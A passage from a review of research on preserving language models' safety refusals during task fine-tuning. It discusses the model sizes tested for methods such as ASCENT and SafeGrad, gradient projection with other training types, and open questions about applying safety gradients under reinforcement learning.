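The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ASCENT improved on all four tasks. Qi and colleagues adjusted only the shared attention layers of this mixture-of-experts model, not the experts, which contain most of its weights. The largest dense model was Gemma-3-12B. SafeGrad's own tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and the retest used models of up to 9 billion, so there is little evidence about how SafeGrad or the safety filter behaves in models as large as the ones companies use for their most demanding work.

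All of the task training in these papers is supervised, so the model learns to reproduce given answers. Two groups have used projection with other kinds of training, but their aim was to protect general abilities during safety training. Sun and colleagues tested it with supervised training, direct preference optimisation, and the two in sequence, on 10,000 safety examples. Niu and colleagues used it with reinforcement learning.

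Teaching a task with reinforcement learning, while a safety gradient protects refusals, would be a different test. The model learns from the scores of answers it writes itself, so the task gradient tends to be noisier, and the rewards may favour behaviour that no example in the data shows. The safety gradient might add relatively little computation to each step, because generating answers already takes up much of it, but these papers do not measure the added computation or the safety gradient's effect in this setting.
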